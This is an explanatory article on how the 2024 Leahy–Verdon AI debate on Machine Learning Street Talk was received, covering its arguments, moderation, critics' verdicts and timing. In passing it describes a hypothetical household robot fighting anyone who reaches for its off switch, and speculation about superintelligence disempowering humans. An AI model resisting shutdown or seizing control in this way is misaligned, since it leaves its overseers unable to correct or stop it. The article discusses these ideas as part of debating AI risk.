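# How the Connor Leahy–Beff Jezos debate on AI was received

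## The debate, its speakers and how its host presented it

The Leahy–Jezos debate was a three-hour argument about artificial intelligence between Connor Leahy, who warns that AI could end humanity, and Guillaume Verdon (Beff Jezos), who wants people to build it as fast as they can. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), hosted by Tim Scarfe, released it on 3 February 2024 as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*.

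In that title, "e/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, a movement that Verdon founded on Twitter under the name Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. Its followers believe that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible. A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction. The word is often an insult. Accelerationists also use the insult "decel" for anyone who wants to slow technology down.

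### The two speakers

Leahy, a German-American researcher, became known for his work on large language models. He co-founded EleutherAI, a collective that trained such models and released them for free, and then founded Conjecture, an AI safety research company. He ran Conjecture at the time of the debate and until 2026, according to the biography in Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, and is now US director of the campaign group ControlAI.

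Leahy's central fear is that something cleverer than humans will appear and want the resources that humans use. If that happens, he expects it to win, as he told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025). The machine would not need to hate anyone. In Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, he described a household robot whose only goal is to bring coffee. It would fight off anyone who reached for its off switch, because being off would stop it from bringing the coffee. He wanted limits on computing power until researchers understood the risks better, though he thought they could in principle learn to give AI systems acceptable goals. His concern also went beyond AI. A commenter under *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, one viewer's running notes on the forum LessWrong, copied out parts of a machine transcript in which Leahy says he fundamentally cares about "the stewardship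 of technology". AI was the most pressing case, and in an earlier generation, he said, he would have cared about nuclear weapons.

Verdon is a Canadian physicist and quantum computing researcher who founded Extropic, a start-up that designs computing hardware, though the podcast Manifold introduces him as best known for e/acc. His case for acceleration starts from thermodynamics. Living things survive by finding and using free energy, which is energy that can do work. Intelligence makes them better at this, so a civilisation that grows will tend to outlast one that doesn't. Civilisations grow through markets and technology. The e/acc manifesto adds that intelligence need not stay in biological bodies, and will probably need other kinds of bodies to spread to the stars. Verdon was also motivated by what he recalled in the podcast series *The Last Invention* as a "somewhat contagious pessimism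 throughout society", and he put the choice as "accelerate or die".

In Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025), Liron Shapira, who thinks doom is likely and argued with Verdon online in 2023, gives an unfriendly summary of what this implied about the danger of AI. He says accelerationists think superintelligence is unlikely to disempower humanity because disempowerment would contradict their rule that speeding up a new technology is always beneficial. Verdon's eventual answer to Leahy was milder.

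### How the debate came about

Beff Jezos was anonymous until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Verdon with the help of voice-matching software. Many people who disliked his views still objected to the unmasking. Verdon confirmed that he was Jezos and used the attention to promote his start-up, which had been working in secret.

Verdon's unmasking as Beff Jezos led people to ask him to defend his ideas in person. He turned down a debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and said he would face Leahy instead. Bettors on a prediction market gave the Leahy debate an 83 per cent chance of happening, and it took place. In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Verdon with keeping his pledge.

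Before the debate, there was confusion about what Verdon believed. Mowshowitz had written about e/acc in December and concluded that Verdon would accept the death of all humans if something more intelligent took over. Some readers objected in the comments that he had misunderstood Verdon, and quoted passages of the manifesto about preserving consciousness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the people who expect AI to kill everyone, doubted that he and Verdon would have anything to debate, since they seemed to agree about what would happen and to differ only on whether it was good. One commenter replied that a debate which established even that much might be quite valuable. Some of Verdon's critics hoped that a public debate would at least show them what he thought.

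### The course of the argument

Leahy asked most of the questions, many of them in the form "if X, would you accept Y?" He later explained this method in remarks that a commenter reproduced under *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*. If someone would publish an AI even assuming it was dangerous, he argued, debating the evidence of danger wastes everyone's time because it can't change that person's decision. If the person would hold the AI back, the debate can move on to the evidence.

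Leahy began by asking whether there is any technology that society should ban. Verdon took a long time to answer. According to the viewer who wrote the notes, who placed himself between the camps but closer to e/acc in practice, Verdon eventually conceded that a ban might be right for some technologies. The discussion then turned to leaded petrol, a very good real example. Companies sold it for decades while the lead poisoned people, and governments had to step in to end it. An accelerationist who approves of that ban accepts that markets do not correct every harm by themselves.

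Leahy then turned to a stranger example. He asked Verdon whether somebody who had found a way to cause the collapse of a false vacuum should hide the method. Physicists have speculated that empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If so, a disturbance could in theory tip one spot into a lower state, and the change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The example is deliberately absurd. The device has no benefits to weigh against the harm, so the question is only whether anyone may ever withhold knowledge. Verdon countered with a hypothetical about dangerous aliens, probably meaning that a civilisation which restrains itself may one day meet another that did not. They then discussed how much risk each of them would tolerate.

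Leahy next argued that if growth is what ultimately matters, everything else people care about must give way whenever it conflicts with growth. He said his own values were more like puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon asked why he liked friendship, then answered that evolution had made him like it. Leahy said this mixed up "is" and "ought". Under this distinction, which comes from the philosopher David Hume, explaining how people came to want something does not settle whether they should want it. The distinction mattered because e/acc moves from a claim about physics (the universe favours systems that grow) to a claim about ethics (people should therefore pursue growth), and Leahy was testing whether the second follows from the first.

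AI itself got its own chapter only after an hour, and the talk soon moved to war and competition between states. Leahy then asked whether the designs of the F-16, an American fighter jet, should be open source, free for anyone to copy. He pressed for an answer, then said he had only been probing Verdon's intuition. He went on to the question this had been leading to, whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be open source. Anyone who would keep the designs secret but release the AI would need to justify the difference. Leahy may need to as well, since he co-founded EleutherAI, which had released its own models to the public. The viewer's notes record no straight answer from Verdon. One of Leahy's defenders in the comments thought Verdon believed that open source is always good.

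The next chapter is about offence and defence. The harm a leaked design can do depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. A commenter on the notes compares machine guns with engineered viruses. A large government has a hundred machine guns for every one that a private person can buy or build, so the gun does not overturn public order. An engineered virus might be cheap to make, while saving each patient takes a lot of labour and equipment. Leahy's case depends on powerful AI being more like the virus.

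Thermodynamics returned when they got to morality. Verdon denied that e/acc aims to maximise entropy, roughly disorder, and said it was about maximising free energy. Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to collapse the false vacuum. The viewer thought this was pure bad faith. A commenter who also thought that Leahy had debated badly nonetheless defended the question, on the ground that Verdon had claimed the support of a specific piece of physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. This compares how likely a process is to run forwards, producing an amount of entropy $\sigma$, with how likely its reverse is to undo it:

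$$\frac{P_{\text{forward}}(\sigma)}{P_{\text{reverse}}(-\sigma)} = e^{\sigma}$$

The ratio rises exponentially with the entropy, and the formula makes no exceptions, so an ethics derived from it would seem to count a cosmic catastrophe that releases enormous energy as a success. Another commenter suggested that Verdon had misspoken and meant the rate at which a civilisation uses up free energy, which is closer to what he had written elsewhere. Mowshowitz reports that Verdon briefly admitted at one point that free energy and growth were not his only ultimate values. That answers Leahy's question, but it also means that Verdon's ethics can't rest on physics alone.

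The longest stretch of the debate concerned institutions and regulation. Neither man trusted existing institutions. Leahy said that civilisation as it stands cannot handle very powerful technology, but he thought people could build institutions that would cope, and he wanted the fixes made before the technology arrived. Verdon opposed giving institutions more power and, according to the summary that MLST published with the episode, stressed the dangers of too much legislation and of centralised control. He defended people's freedom to build things, or to go and live in the woods without them. Leahy retorted that libertarians are like house cats, which have no idea how much they depend on the household. While arguing that society must set bounds on competition, Leahy also made a remark about violence that Verdon later held against him.

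Near the end, more than two and a half hours in, Leahy stated his main argument in full. He said that a civilisation that keeps rolling dice, with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, will at some point "roll death", though he did not claim to know which invention would go wrong, or when. He had in mind the Cold War, when, by his account, on two occasions only one person had prevented a nuclear launch.

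If each roll carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving *n* rolls is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37 per cent after a hundred rolls and under 1 per cent after five hundred. Large benefits from the average roll don't make up for this, because a civilisation that has been destroyed cannot receive them. Leahy called the world "non-ergodic", meaning that an average taken across many possible worlds can be a poor guide to what happens to a single world over time. The argument does depend on the risk per roll not shrinking too fast. If people learn as they go, it may shrink fast enough for them to survive indefinitely. Leahy insisted on a plan because he saw no reason to expect the risk to shrink unless somebody worked at it.

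Verdon did not reject the conclusion outright. He said society should make policy and improve its institutions, but that it was far too early to do so. Leahy asked how anyone would know when the time had come, and Verdon said only that it had not come yet. According to the viewer, Leahy ended up yelling at Verdon that he had no plan.

### Scarfe's presentation

After three hours, Leahy and Verdon were arguing largely about timing, which is not what Scarfe's presentation of the debate had led listeners to expect. His episode notes jokingly call Leahy "the world's second-most famous AI doomer" (presumably after Yudkowsky) and present Verdon as the founder of the e/acc movement. The descriptions are uneven, because Verdon is identified by the name he chose for his own movement and Leahy by a label his opponents like to use. The rest of the notes is much milder, with talk of steering humanity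 "towards a more optimal path". The video version opens with several minutes of highlights, which Mowshowitz advised his readers to skip.

Mowshowitz wrote that Scarfe, the moderator, "almost entirely stayed out of it" and intervened well when he did, which made the debate fair to both men. One of Leahy's defenders, commenting on *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, thought Verdon was evading the questions and the moderator should have intervened. They can both be right, because a moderator who stays silent may not intend to favour either side, but a debater who relies on yes-or-no questions then has to press for answers himself. If he shouts "answer the question" three times, he looks like a bully even if he is owed an answer.

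MLST's notes to the video link to a map of the debate made with the Society Library. Paying supporters on the subscription site Patreon could also hear two further interviews, one with Leahy and his colleague Daniel Clothiaux before the debate and one with both debaters after it. On 21 April 2024 Scarfe released both interviews to everybody, along with behind-the-scenes footage, in an episode of an hour and twenty minutes, MLST's *Connor Leahy* (2024). Leahy had spent most of the debate examining Verdon's views, and here he had room to explain his own on life as a process that "rides entropy", on why ethics needs to treat questions of fact, decision and taste separately, and on the kind of competent, incorruptible institutions he wanted. His introduction no longer included the word "doomer" and now described him as "one of the most famous names in the AI alignment movement", alignment being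 the effort to make AI systems pursue goals that suit people.

In the April notes, Scarfe also writes that the episode does not endorse either e/acc or "AGI agential existential risk", and that the hosts consider both views "quite extreme". "AGI agential existential risk" refers to the idea that a highly capable AI, pursuing its own goals, could kill humanity or permanently take away humanity's control over its future. Scarfe had attached no such disclaimer to the February episode.

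The title promises a showdown and the disclaimer calls both speakers extreme, so both present the two men as far apart. The disclaimer also places the host between them. That position is not neutral, because whether Leahy's fear is extreme or correct was the point in dispute. MLST also had a commercial reason to present the debate this way, since it said it was funded entirely by Patreon donations, and a fight is easier to sell than a disagreement about when to start regulating. The recording does not fit this framing very well. Jezos, the accelerationist, allowed that society might ban some technologies, and Leahy, the doomer, said that AI was not the main thing he cared about.

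## How the two camps judged it afterwards

Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Leahy and Verdon each initially called the debate a good discussion, and he agreed. His review, from later that February, is the fullest verdict from the safety side. It contains eighty timestamped notes, which he took as he listened because he knew he would never go back through three hours of argument to check a point. He also had some reason to be careful after the complaints about his December post.

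### Mowshowitz's three Jezoses

Mowshowitz thought he had heard two different versions of Verdon in the debate, and that a third, whom he knew from Twitter, had stayed away. He named all three after Verdon's handle, Based Beff Jezos. ("Based" is internet slang for someone who says what he thinks and doesn't care who minds.)

Mowshowitz liked the version of Verdon he called "Actually Based" Jezos and said he could happily work with such a person. This Jezos "talks price", meaning that he accepts the principle and argues about the amount, such as how much risk to run or how many rules to have. Verdon went further than Mowshowitz would on several questions, but Mowshowitz was still much closer to him than to mainstream opinion. Mowshowitz also thought that he, Verdon and Leahy had remarkably similar pictures of how the world works, and Leahy had noted the similarity too. The remaining differences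 mattered because they changed what each man wanted to do.

Verdon told Manifold in 2026 that he used to want pure decentralisation but had come to think some balance was important. He argued that very little information about an economy reaches the people at the top, so they should send only a few coarse instructions back down. His model was the US Federal Reserve, which makes one choice and leaves the rest to companies. He could imagine some regulation of AI, but wanted none until people had figured out how the technology works. Leahy also thought that people did not yet understand AI, but he wanted limits on computing power until they did.

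The answer depends partly on which mistake is easier to undo. A government can repeal a bad rule, but Verdon doubts that it will. He argues that companies with bad cultures go bust, while badly run governments survive and so adapt slowly. Leahy would reply that a civilisation can't correct its mistakes after it has died.

Mowshowitz also thought Verdon had asked Leahy some excellent questions, many of which lack good answers. MLST lists a seven-minute chapter on what Leahy himself would do, where his position is weakest. A limit on computing power needs an institution strong enough to enforce it on everybody and trustworthy enough to hold that much power. Leahy trusts no existing institution that far and wants to build better ones first. But one of his defenders, commenting under *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, says Leahy expects dangerous AI within decades, perhaps much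 sooner, which would leave little time to build such an institution.

Verdon was still making this point two years later. He told Manifold that if governments banned advanced chips for everyone else, they would use their advantage to secure more power. He also expected China and the United States to secretly break any agreement to pause AI, because each would have too much to gain. Even if all these objections to Leahy's remedy hold, Leahy could still be right about the danger.

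Mowshowitz had more trouble with the version of Verdon he called "Bold Based" Jezos, who was also civil but kept switching between a reasonable claim and a far stronger one. The usual name for this is a motte and bailey, though both debaters called it "bait and switch". Mowshowitz noticed that Verdon liked phrases such as "all we are saying is", but claimed a good deal more a few minutes before or after using them.

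Verdon mostly argued as if growth were the ultimate value, though he briefly admitted he had others. Mowshowitz could not tell whether Verdon worshipped what he called "the God of Civilization", because the answer kept changing.

Verdon kept switching from bold claims to modest ones after the debate. In the Manifold interview, he said that humanity's destiny is to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they command. Some people may refuse, he said, but others will leave them behind, so the choice is to accelerate or die. Shortly afterwards, he said that it pays to be open-minded about new technologies and that closed-mindedness is shortsighted, adding, "That's all I'm saying." Leahy could accept the claim about open-mindedness without changing his views, and it doesn't support the claim about destiny.

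When some rationalists, members of the community around LessWrong, asked Jezos why he wanted to maximise suffering, he told them that suffering isn't even objective from the standpoint of physics. In the same answer, he warned that doomers might create a regime that causes a lot of suffering. If suffering counts against such a regime, it has to count against reckless acceleration too.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's review objected to Verdon's growth claim, writing that the word for whatever is most inclined towards growth is "cancer", which tends to kill its host. The hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless evidently raised the same objection that month, since their episode *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024) has a chapter called "Cancer Also Grows?" By 2026 Verdon had a better version of the claim, saying that he wanted to maximise the "coherence time" of civilisation,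 meaning roughly how long it holds together. A cancer does badly on that measure, and so does collapsing the false vacuum, the cosmic catastrophe Leahy had asked him about.

This is a real improvement, but it makes Leahy's main argument relevant again, because anyone who wants civilisation to last as long as possible has to worry about gambles that could end it. The two men would then differ mostly over whose civilisation has to survive. Verdon says he tries to be impartial between biological life and machines. He thinks that humans who stay as they are will become less and less fit and die out, and that the alternatives are to change their genes quickly or merge with machines. Leahy wants a future that still has people, puppies and friendship in it.

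This doesn't prove that Verdon was dishonest. People speak imprecisely in a three-hour conversation, and he may sincerely think that his strong claims follow from his modest ones. Mowshowitz's method also slightly favors his own views, because the "reasonable" Jezos tends to be the one who agrees with him, and Mowshowitz admitted that he could not always tell which Jezos was speaking. But his test is fair, because anybody can find an "all we are saying is" in the recording and listen to what Verdon said before and after it.

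The third was "Caustic Based" Jezos, the Twitter persona, whom Mowshowitz called a liar and a troll, among other insults. He was glad this character had not turned up, because the debate was less dramatic and more fruitful without him. He thought outsiders could not know which Jezos was the real one and could only look at how Verdon behaved in public.

Verdon's own later explanation fits Mowshowitz's description fairly well. He told Manifold that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character" and that he did not want people to associate it with his actual demeanour. He said Twitter's algorithm rewarded all engagement, including furious disagreement, so opinion on any question ended up in two extreme clusters. He thought the Bay Area already had a cluster of people worried about AI, and that to create a rival one he had to take the opposite extreme, even if his own opinions lay somewhere in between.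 He added that he could send a hundred blunt posts in a day, whereas a careful one took a long time and hardly anybody read it, so he kept the nuance for podcasts.

That may well be right about Twitter. It also makes Verdon's posts a poor guide to what he believes, and his known verdict on the debate comes from those posts.

### Verdon's complaint about Leahy

After the debate, Verdon wrote on X that Leahy had been grandstanding. He also invited Eliezer Yudkowsky to debate him. Mowshowitz, who reports both posts, welcomed the invitation but did not count on a debate happening. He conceded that some of Leahy's questions were a bit like gotchas, but thought they had a clear purpose.

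Verdon was not alone in his complaint. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, by a viewer who belonged to neither camp, criticises both men's performances but is much harder on Leahy. The viewer suspected that Verdon had come in good faith without a plan, and that Leahy had wanted an easy win and had set out to show that Verdon was evil and a hypocrite. The debate did not change the viewer's opinion of AI risk, but it made him more sceptical of people who treat Leahy as an authority on it.

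The charge of grandstanding fits some of Leahy's moments better than it fits his overall approach. His jibe about libertarians and house cats was certainly meant for the audience, and the shouting added to the impression. But he spent most of the first two hours asking about Verdon's views.

Verdon made a more interesting criticism in 2026, though he aimed it at rationalists in general. He told Manifold that they want to argue purely in words, where it is easy to hide a bad assumption, and that perfect reasoning from a false assumption can still lead to a false conclusion. Physicists have to check their ideas against measurements, so he tries to take his own assumptions only from the laws of physics. Hidden assumptions are a reasonable worry in a debate that spent so long on imaginary devices. But the laws of physics don't give the probability that a particular AI system will turn on its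 makers, or the amount of risk worth taking. Verdon has to get his beliefs about those from somewhere else, and they are as open to question as Leahy's.

Verdon also judges his public arguments by the people they convert. He said he gets messages all the time from former doomers who had been depressed about the future, one of whom had started a company instead of joining an AI safety lab. He also said he can "flip" people when they meet him in person and find a "warm Canadian". He thinks others resist partly because rejecting evidence takes the brain less effort than rebuilding its picture of the world, and partly because they are afraid of losing their friends. Some of them probably are afraid of that, but both explanations could also apply to accelerationists who reject opposing arguments. Verdon is also less likely to hear from people he failed to persuade, since they have little reason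 to write to him.

In 2026 Verdon said that he was still happy to debate anyone one-on-one, although it was a lot of work and he could have been building chips instead. Mowshowitz was glad to have gone through one such debate in detail but saw no need ever to do it again. What Verdon posted afterwards put him off more than the debate itself.

### The quarrel over violence

The worst of those posts concerned a thought experiment Leahy used to argue that society must set limits on competition. Rival companies, for instance, may undercut each other's prices but not murder each other's staff. The thought experiment apparently involved shooting Verdon in the head. One of Leahy's defenders, commenting under *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, calls it the "headshot comment".

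According to Mowshowitz, Verdon pointed out that the remark was a mistake, showed no real concern about it and continued the discussion. Mowshowitz thought this was exactly the right response.

In a later X post quoting the account AI Safety Memes, Verdon accused Leahy of calling for violence. According to Mowshowitz, Verdon also kept labelling his opponents as future terrorists.

Mowshowitz answered that, in context, he took Leahy to be describing the social contract, in which people give up violence against one another and the state enforces this through its monopoly on force. That arrangement lets two men who think each other's ideas are disastrous sit in a studio and talk. Leahy needed an example of a limit on competition that nobody disputes, and the rule against killing is about as good as there is. On this reading, Verdon had turned an appeal to the rule into a call to break it. Mowshowitz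 thought the charge was either deliberate nonsense or a sign of serious paranoia, and he had seen no paranoia in the debate.

He still considered the remark a tactical error, because Leahy didn't need it and it was likely to inflame the discussion more than clarify it. The defender in the comments, who agreed with Leahy about practically everything else, was harsher. This commenter found the remark embarrassing and said that hypotheticals that could pass for veiled death threats against the other speaker are "just plain rude", but did not believe Leahy had meant it as a threat.

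The best defence of Verdon is that he had reason to be nervous. Forbes had published his real name only two months earlier. Some people in Leahy's camp believe that building AI as fast as possible could kill everyone, and an unstable listener who shared that belief might take a line about shooting Verdon more seriously than Leahy intended. That is a good reason for Leahy to have picked another example, but it does not show that he was asking anyone to do anything. Verdon heard the whole remark from across the table and treated it as a slip. He might have become frightened later, but that would not change what Leahy had said.

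His broader worry is easier to defend, even if he was wrong about Leahy. In 2026 he told Manifold that AI systems currently have little or no interest in their own survival. If that changes, he argued, a human subculture that wants to unplug machines and "bomb the data centers" could cause the war between people and machines that he is trying to avoid.

Verdon may also have discussed the quarrel on Bankless. The episode appeared on the podcast's own site on 9 February, six days after the debate, and was generally released on the 12th. It includes a three-minute chapter called "e/acc vs. Decels…Violence?" The timing only weakly suggests a connection, because Bankless gave no recording date, and its notes do not mention the debate. Its list of further listening links to a different recording with Leahy under the heading "The Decels".

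### Claims of victory and coverage

Claims of outright victory are hard to trace to any named person in either camp. Mowshowitz introduced the debate like a boxing match, but he assessed the arguments without naming a winner. Anonymous commenters did pick winners, but their choices don't show what a whole movement thought.

When Verdon told Manifold "we won", he was talking about American policy rather than his debate with Leahy. He claimed that e/acc had created a second body of opinion that kept the government from over-regulating AI, "at least for now".

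MLST's April follow-up is the closest thing to a podcast recap. It ends with more than twenty minutes of a joint interview with the two men, recorded on the day of the debate. Earlier in the episode, Leahy spends a couple of minutes discussing e/acc and Verdon.

Established news outlets seem to have ignored the three-hour debate in February, although Forbes had run a story in December identifying Verdon as Beff Jezos.

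## Whether the debate stalled on definitions and hypotheticals

*My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* is by a viewer who hoped the video would give him solid reasons not to develop AI at full speed, ideally ones he hadn't heard before. An hour in, he called it "insufferable" and wrote, "For the love of god, please talk about the actual topic." As far as he could tell, the two men had settled only one concrete point, that some technologies might deserve a ban. They had spent the rest of the time on a device for destroying the universe, dangerous aliens, and whether someone who values growth can value anything else.

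The first direct argument he heard for worrying about AI was Leahy's argument about rolling dice, about two hours and forty minutes in. He counted five or ten minutes of real discussion before it turned into yelling, after which the conversation moved on to rocket flight paths and Neanderthals. He thought that Leahy had spent hours arguing that nobody should destroy the world, which Verdon did not deny, when the actual dispute was whether AI would destroy it. He would have preferred a debate in which Leahy said early on that AI built too soon will kill everyone, Verdon gave his reasons for thinking the risk is low, Leahy said which of those reasons fail, and they continued until they found exactly where they disagreed.

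### The timings

The podcast's chapter list allows a rough check. According to MLST, the debate starts at 3:35 and the chapter called "AI discussion" at 1:02:29, so almost 59 minutes go by first. The chapter on what Leahy himself would do begins at 1:43:34, exactly 100 minutes in, give or take a second. Sorting everything before the concluding chapter by subject gives this:

| Subject | Chapters | Minutes |
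|---|---|---|
| Limits on technology in general | Banning technology; leaded petrol; risk tolerance | 26 |
| Imaginary devices and aliens | False vacuum; dangerous aliens | 8 |
| Growth, value and morality | Growth against value; "is" and "ought"; morality | 38 |
| AI, war and weapons | AI; global competition; F-16 designs; offence and defence | 26 |
| Remedies | What Leahy would do; institutions; competition and regulation | 49 |
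| Existential risk | Existential risks and future planning | 9 |

The vacuum and the aliens, which annoyed the viewer so much, take up about a twentieth of the debate. The meaning of growth and value takes up nearly a quarter, but the practical subjects of institutions and regulation get more. The complaint is therefore fair about the first hour but rather unfair about the debate as a whole. It is strongest on AI itself, because the chapter called "AI discussion" lasts five minutes.

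Chapter titles are a crude measure, since the F-16 chapter includes a question about AI and the false vacuum came up again during the discussion of morality. The chapter times also need 5 minutes and 9 seconds added to match the video, according to the description MLStreetTalk (the show's online handle) posted with it. The viewer's own timings already match the video, which puts Leahy's dice argument about two and a half hours after the debate began.

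Whether AI came up "late" also depends on what the debate was for. The episode notes listed "technology, AI policy, and human values" as topics, and Leahy said during the recording that AI was only the most pressing case of a wider problem. Still, someone who chooses to listen to a debate with a "doomer" can reasonably expect to hear about AI risk within the first hour.

### What Leahy was trying to find out

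One of Leahy's defenders in the comments replied that the vacuum question was the actual topic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared invention to drawing marbles from an urn. Most are harmless or useful, but a black one destroys the civilisation that draws it. If the urn may contain a black marble, drawing faster and faster without looking is a bad policy, whichever invention the marble turns out to be. The viewer answered that "AI is a black marble" was the claim in dispute, and that Leahy had disguised it by talking about marbles in general.

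Leahy's stated method was to ask what Verdon would accept *if* a technology were dangerous, and leave the evidence of danger for later. The vacuum question is the cleanest example. Suppose somebody has found a method for destroying the universe. Should they hide it? Verdon could have answered in several ways:

- He could say yes, hide it. Then some knowledge is too dangerous to share, and he can't object to a restriction on AI merely because it is a restriction. He has to look at the size and likelihood of the harm, so the next thing to discuss is the evidence about AI.
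- He could say no, publish it. Then openness matters more to him than everyone's survival, and no evidence about AI could change his mind, since at worst it would show that AI is as bad as the device. Leahy says that more than one person he has debated took this position about releasing dangerous AI.
- He could say that hiding it is pointless because somebody else will find it. This grants that hiding it would be good if it worked. The argument then moves to enforcement, where Leahy's own position is weakest.
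- He could say that no such technology exists. This is a claim about the world, and he would need to defend it.

A commenter defended that last answer on Verdon's behalf, arguing that technology has done more good than harm since the industrial revolution and nobody has drawn a black marble yet, so people who want limits should first prove that one exists. The same commenter also gave a counterargument, that technology did so much good partly because governments stepped in when coal miners were losing their limbs and dying of lung disease. Another problem with the defence is that a civilisation that had drawn a black marble would not have survived, so every civilisation still able to debate the question has never drawn one.

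According to the viewer's notes, Verdon didn't answer yes or no, but asked a counter-question about aliens. In it he compared the danger of a technology with the danger of going without it, which he would have no reason to do if he thought people should publish everything regardless. He had also already accepted that a ban might be right for some technologies. Leahy had therefore more or less got the first answer, though Verdon didn't state it outright.

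By his own method, Leahy should then have moved on to the evidence about AI. Instead, after a couple of minutes on risk tolerance, the two spent 23 minutes on growth, value and the difference between "is" and "ought". Leahy's defender justified this stretch too, arguing that if growth is the only thing Verdon wants for its own sake, his agreement to ban something means little, because he will choose growth whenever the two conflict. The defender cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they optimize hard enough for it.

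The viewer thought this trick would refute anybody. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to stop AI should welcome human extinction, since that would certainly stop it. The defender replied that stopping AI is only a means, whereas Verdon presented growth as the end. That is a good reply, but it works only if Verdon has a single ultimate value, and he briefly admitted to having others. After that, showing that growth alone leads to absurd conclusions could achieve little.

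Verdon could also have quickly answered Leahy's later question, whether e/acc should want to collapse the vacuum for the energy. Another commenter asked how anybody would harness the energy released. If nobody could, the collapse would gain nothing even for someone who cared only about free energy. The viewer's notes don't record Verdon making this point.

Mowshowitz thought it more useful to examine Verdon's views than Leahy's, since people mostly knew where Leahy stood. Mowshowitz and his readers knew, but someone undecided who wanted to hear the case was much less likely to. A commenter on Leahy's side made a related criticism, writing that Leahy should have explained the mistake on the spot when he accused Verdon of mixing up "is" and "ought", so that the audience could see it. Without that explanation, the viewer took the phrase for a password that rationalists use to recognise each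 other.

Verdon was partly to blame for the slow pace. Leahy complained afterwards that a person who takes 20 minutes over a yes-or-no question can use up all the time in a debate. The chapter on whether to ban any technology lasts fifteen and a half minutes, and one viewer thought Verdon had needed about ten minutes to respond.

Leahy and Verdon took two and a half hours to reach a real disagreement, about how much warning there will be, and then frustratingly dropped it. Commenters began arguing about the same question within a few paragraphs. The viewer sided with Verdon, who thought it too early to act. He expected AI to improve gradually and leave plenty of time to stop, and compared worrying now to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Leahy's defender answered that nobody would ignore a comet with a 10 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in a hundred years until it arrived. Another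 commenter replied that Mars can currently support zero people, so the first settler would overpopulate it, and that humanity was shipping everyone there without asking about oxygen. None of these arguments settles how fast AI will improve.

### Two debates from 2023

Perhaps any two people would have done the same with three hours and few rules. Two earlier debates about AI risk give some idea.

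The Munk debate of June 2023 had a fixed resolution, which the debate between Leahy and Verdon lacked. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and two other AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, argued against them. The resolution meant that listeners did not have to wait an hour for AI to come up, but it did not keep the speakers on the point. One critic objected to the argument that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, because speakers who make it are assuming that the resolution is false when they should be arguing that it is. If the chance of extinction were above 10 per cent, it would hardly be a distraction. The viewer who criticised Leahy found the same fault in him, though he was on the other side of the question. Another listener, apparently to the same debate,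 usually finds such debates frustrating because the turns are so short that speakers drop the better points before anyone can answer them, but thought this one, with two speakers a side, had "some depth". The same listener worried that an audience may treat a one-against-one debate as a contest of personalities.

George Hotz, a programmer and entrepreneur, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2023. This is the closer comparison because it was also one against one and loosely run. Miessler (2023), writing more than five months before Leahy debated Verdon, enjoyed it but complained in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate* that it "and all similar debates" fail to isolate the disagreements. He wanted the speakers to find one disagreement, state their positions, listen to a rebuttal and decide whether they had resolved it, then either repeat the process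 or move to the next disagreement. Instead, he heard "39 different versions" of the positions and no decisions.

*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives an example. The two men hurried past the question of whether an AI could improve itself explosively fast, because Yudkowsky thought they did not disagree about it, though the writer thought they did. They then spent a good while on the strategies of superhuman machines, though both accepted that humans can't predict these. The writer also faulted Hotz for saying that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive and then concluding that it must be many decades away. Verdon's "far too early" has a similar weakness if he had no way of telling when it would stop being early.

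In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hotz did most of the attacking, while Yudkowsky had to defend a fixed position. One commenter thought this was a losing position for AI safety advocates, because whoever is on the defensive in public has mostly lost already. Leahy made Verdon do the defending instead, but this meant delaying his own case.

Three debates and a few annoyed listeners are limited evidence, but they suggest that debaters often lose track of what they disagree about, even when they have a formal resolution to argue. The hour it took to reach AI seems more specific to Leahy and Verdon, and seems to have happened because Leahy chose to start with principles and Verdon was slow to answer him.

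### Maps and stricter formats

MLST did try to make the argument easier to follow. Just before the debate starts, the recording includes half a minute about the Society Library, a non-profit run by Jamie Joyce. The video's description links to the map that MLST made with the Society Library. Joyce explained in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 076* that the group links arguments and claims so that they support larger propositions.

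These maps can be enormous. Joyce's essay *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* describes one about Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, that contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence and took around 8,000 hours of research. (The essay responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, who doubts that such projects work, and Joyce had the AI model Claude rewrite it in Alexander's style.) Every sub-question has its own place on the map, with its own evidence and objections, and more than twenty kinds of link connect these items, including "supports", "refutes" and "presupposes".

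The viewer found that last kind missing from the debate. A map built this way would separate "some technologies are too dangerous to release" from "AI is one of them" and show how much support the speakers gave each claim. If the viewer is right, the second would have little. But a map drawn after the debate can only record that a question went unanswered. Joyce acknowledges this limit, saying her maps are for everyone except the people in the argument.

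Others have tried to change debates while they are happening. *Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest* starts from the theory that debaters don't admit where they are wrong because they have to worry about how they look to the audience. Its writer ran two debates about AI with firmer moderation than usual and looked for ways to protect the speakers' status. Verdon had a movement watching him, so he had a lot of status to lose by answering Leahy plainly.

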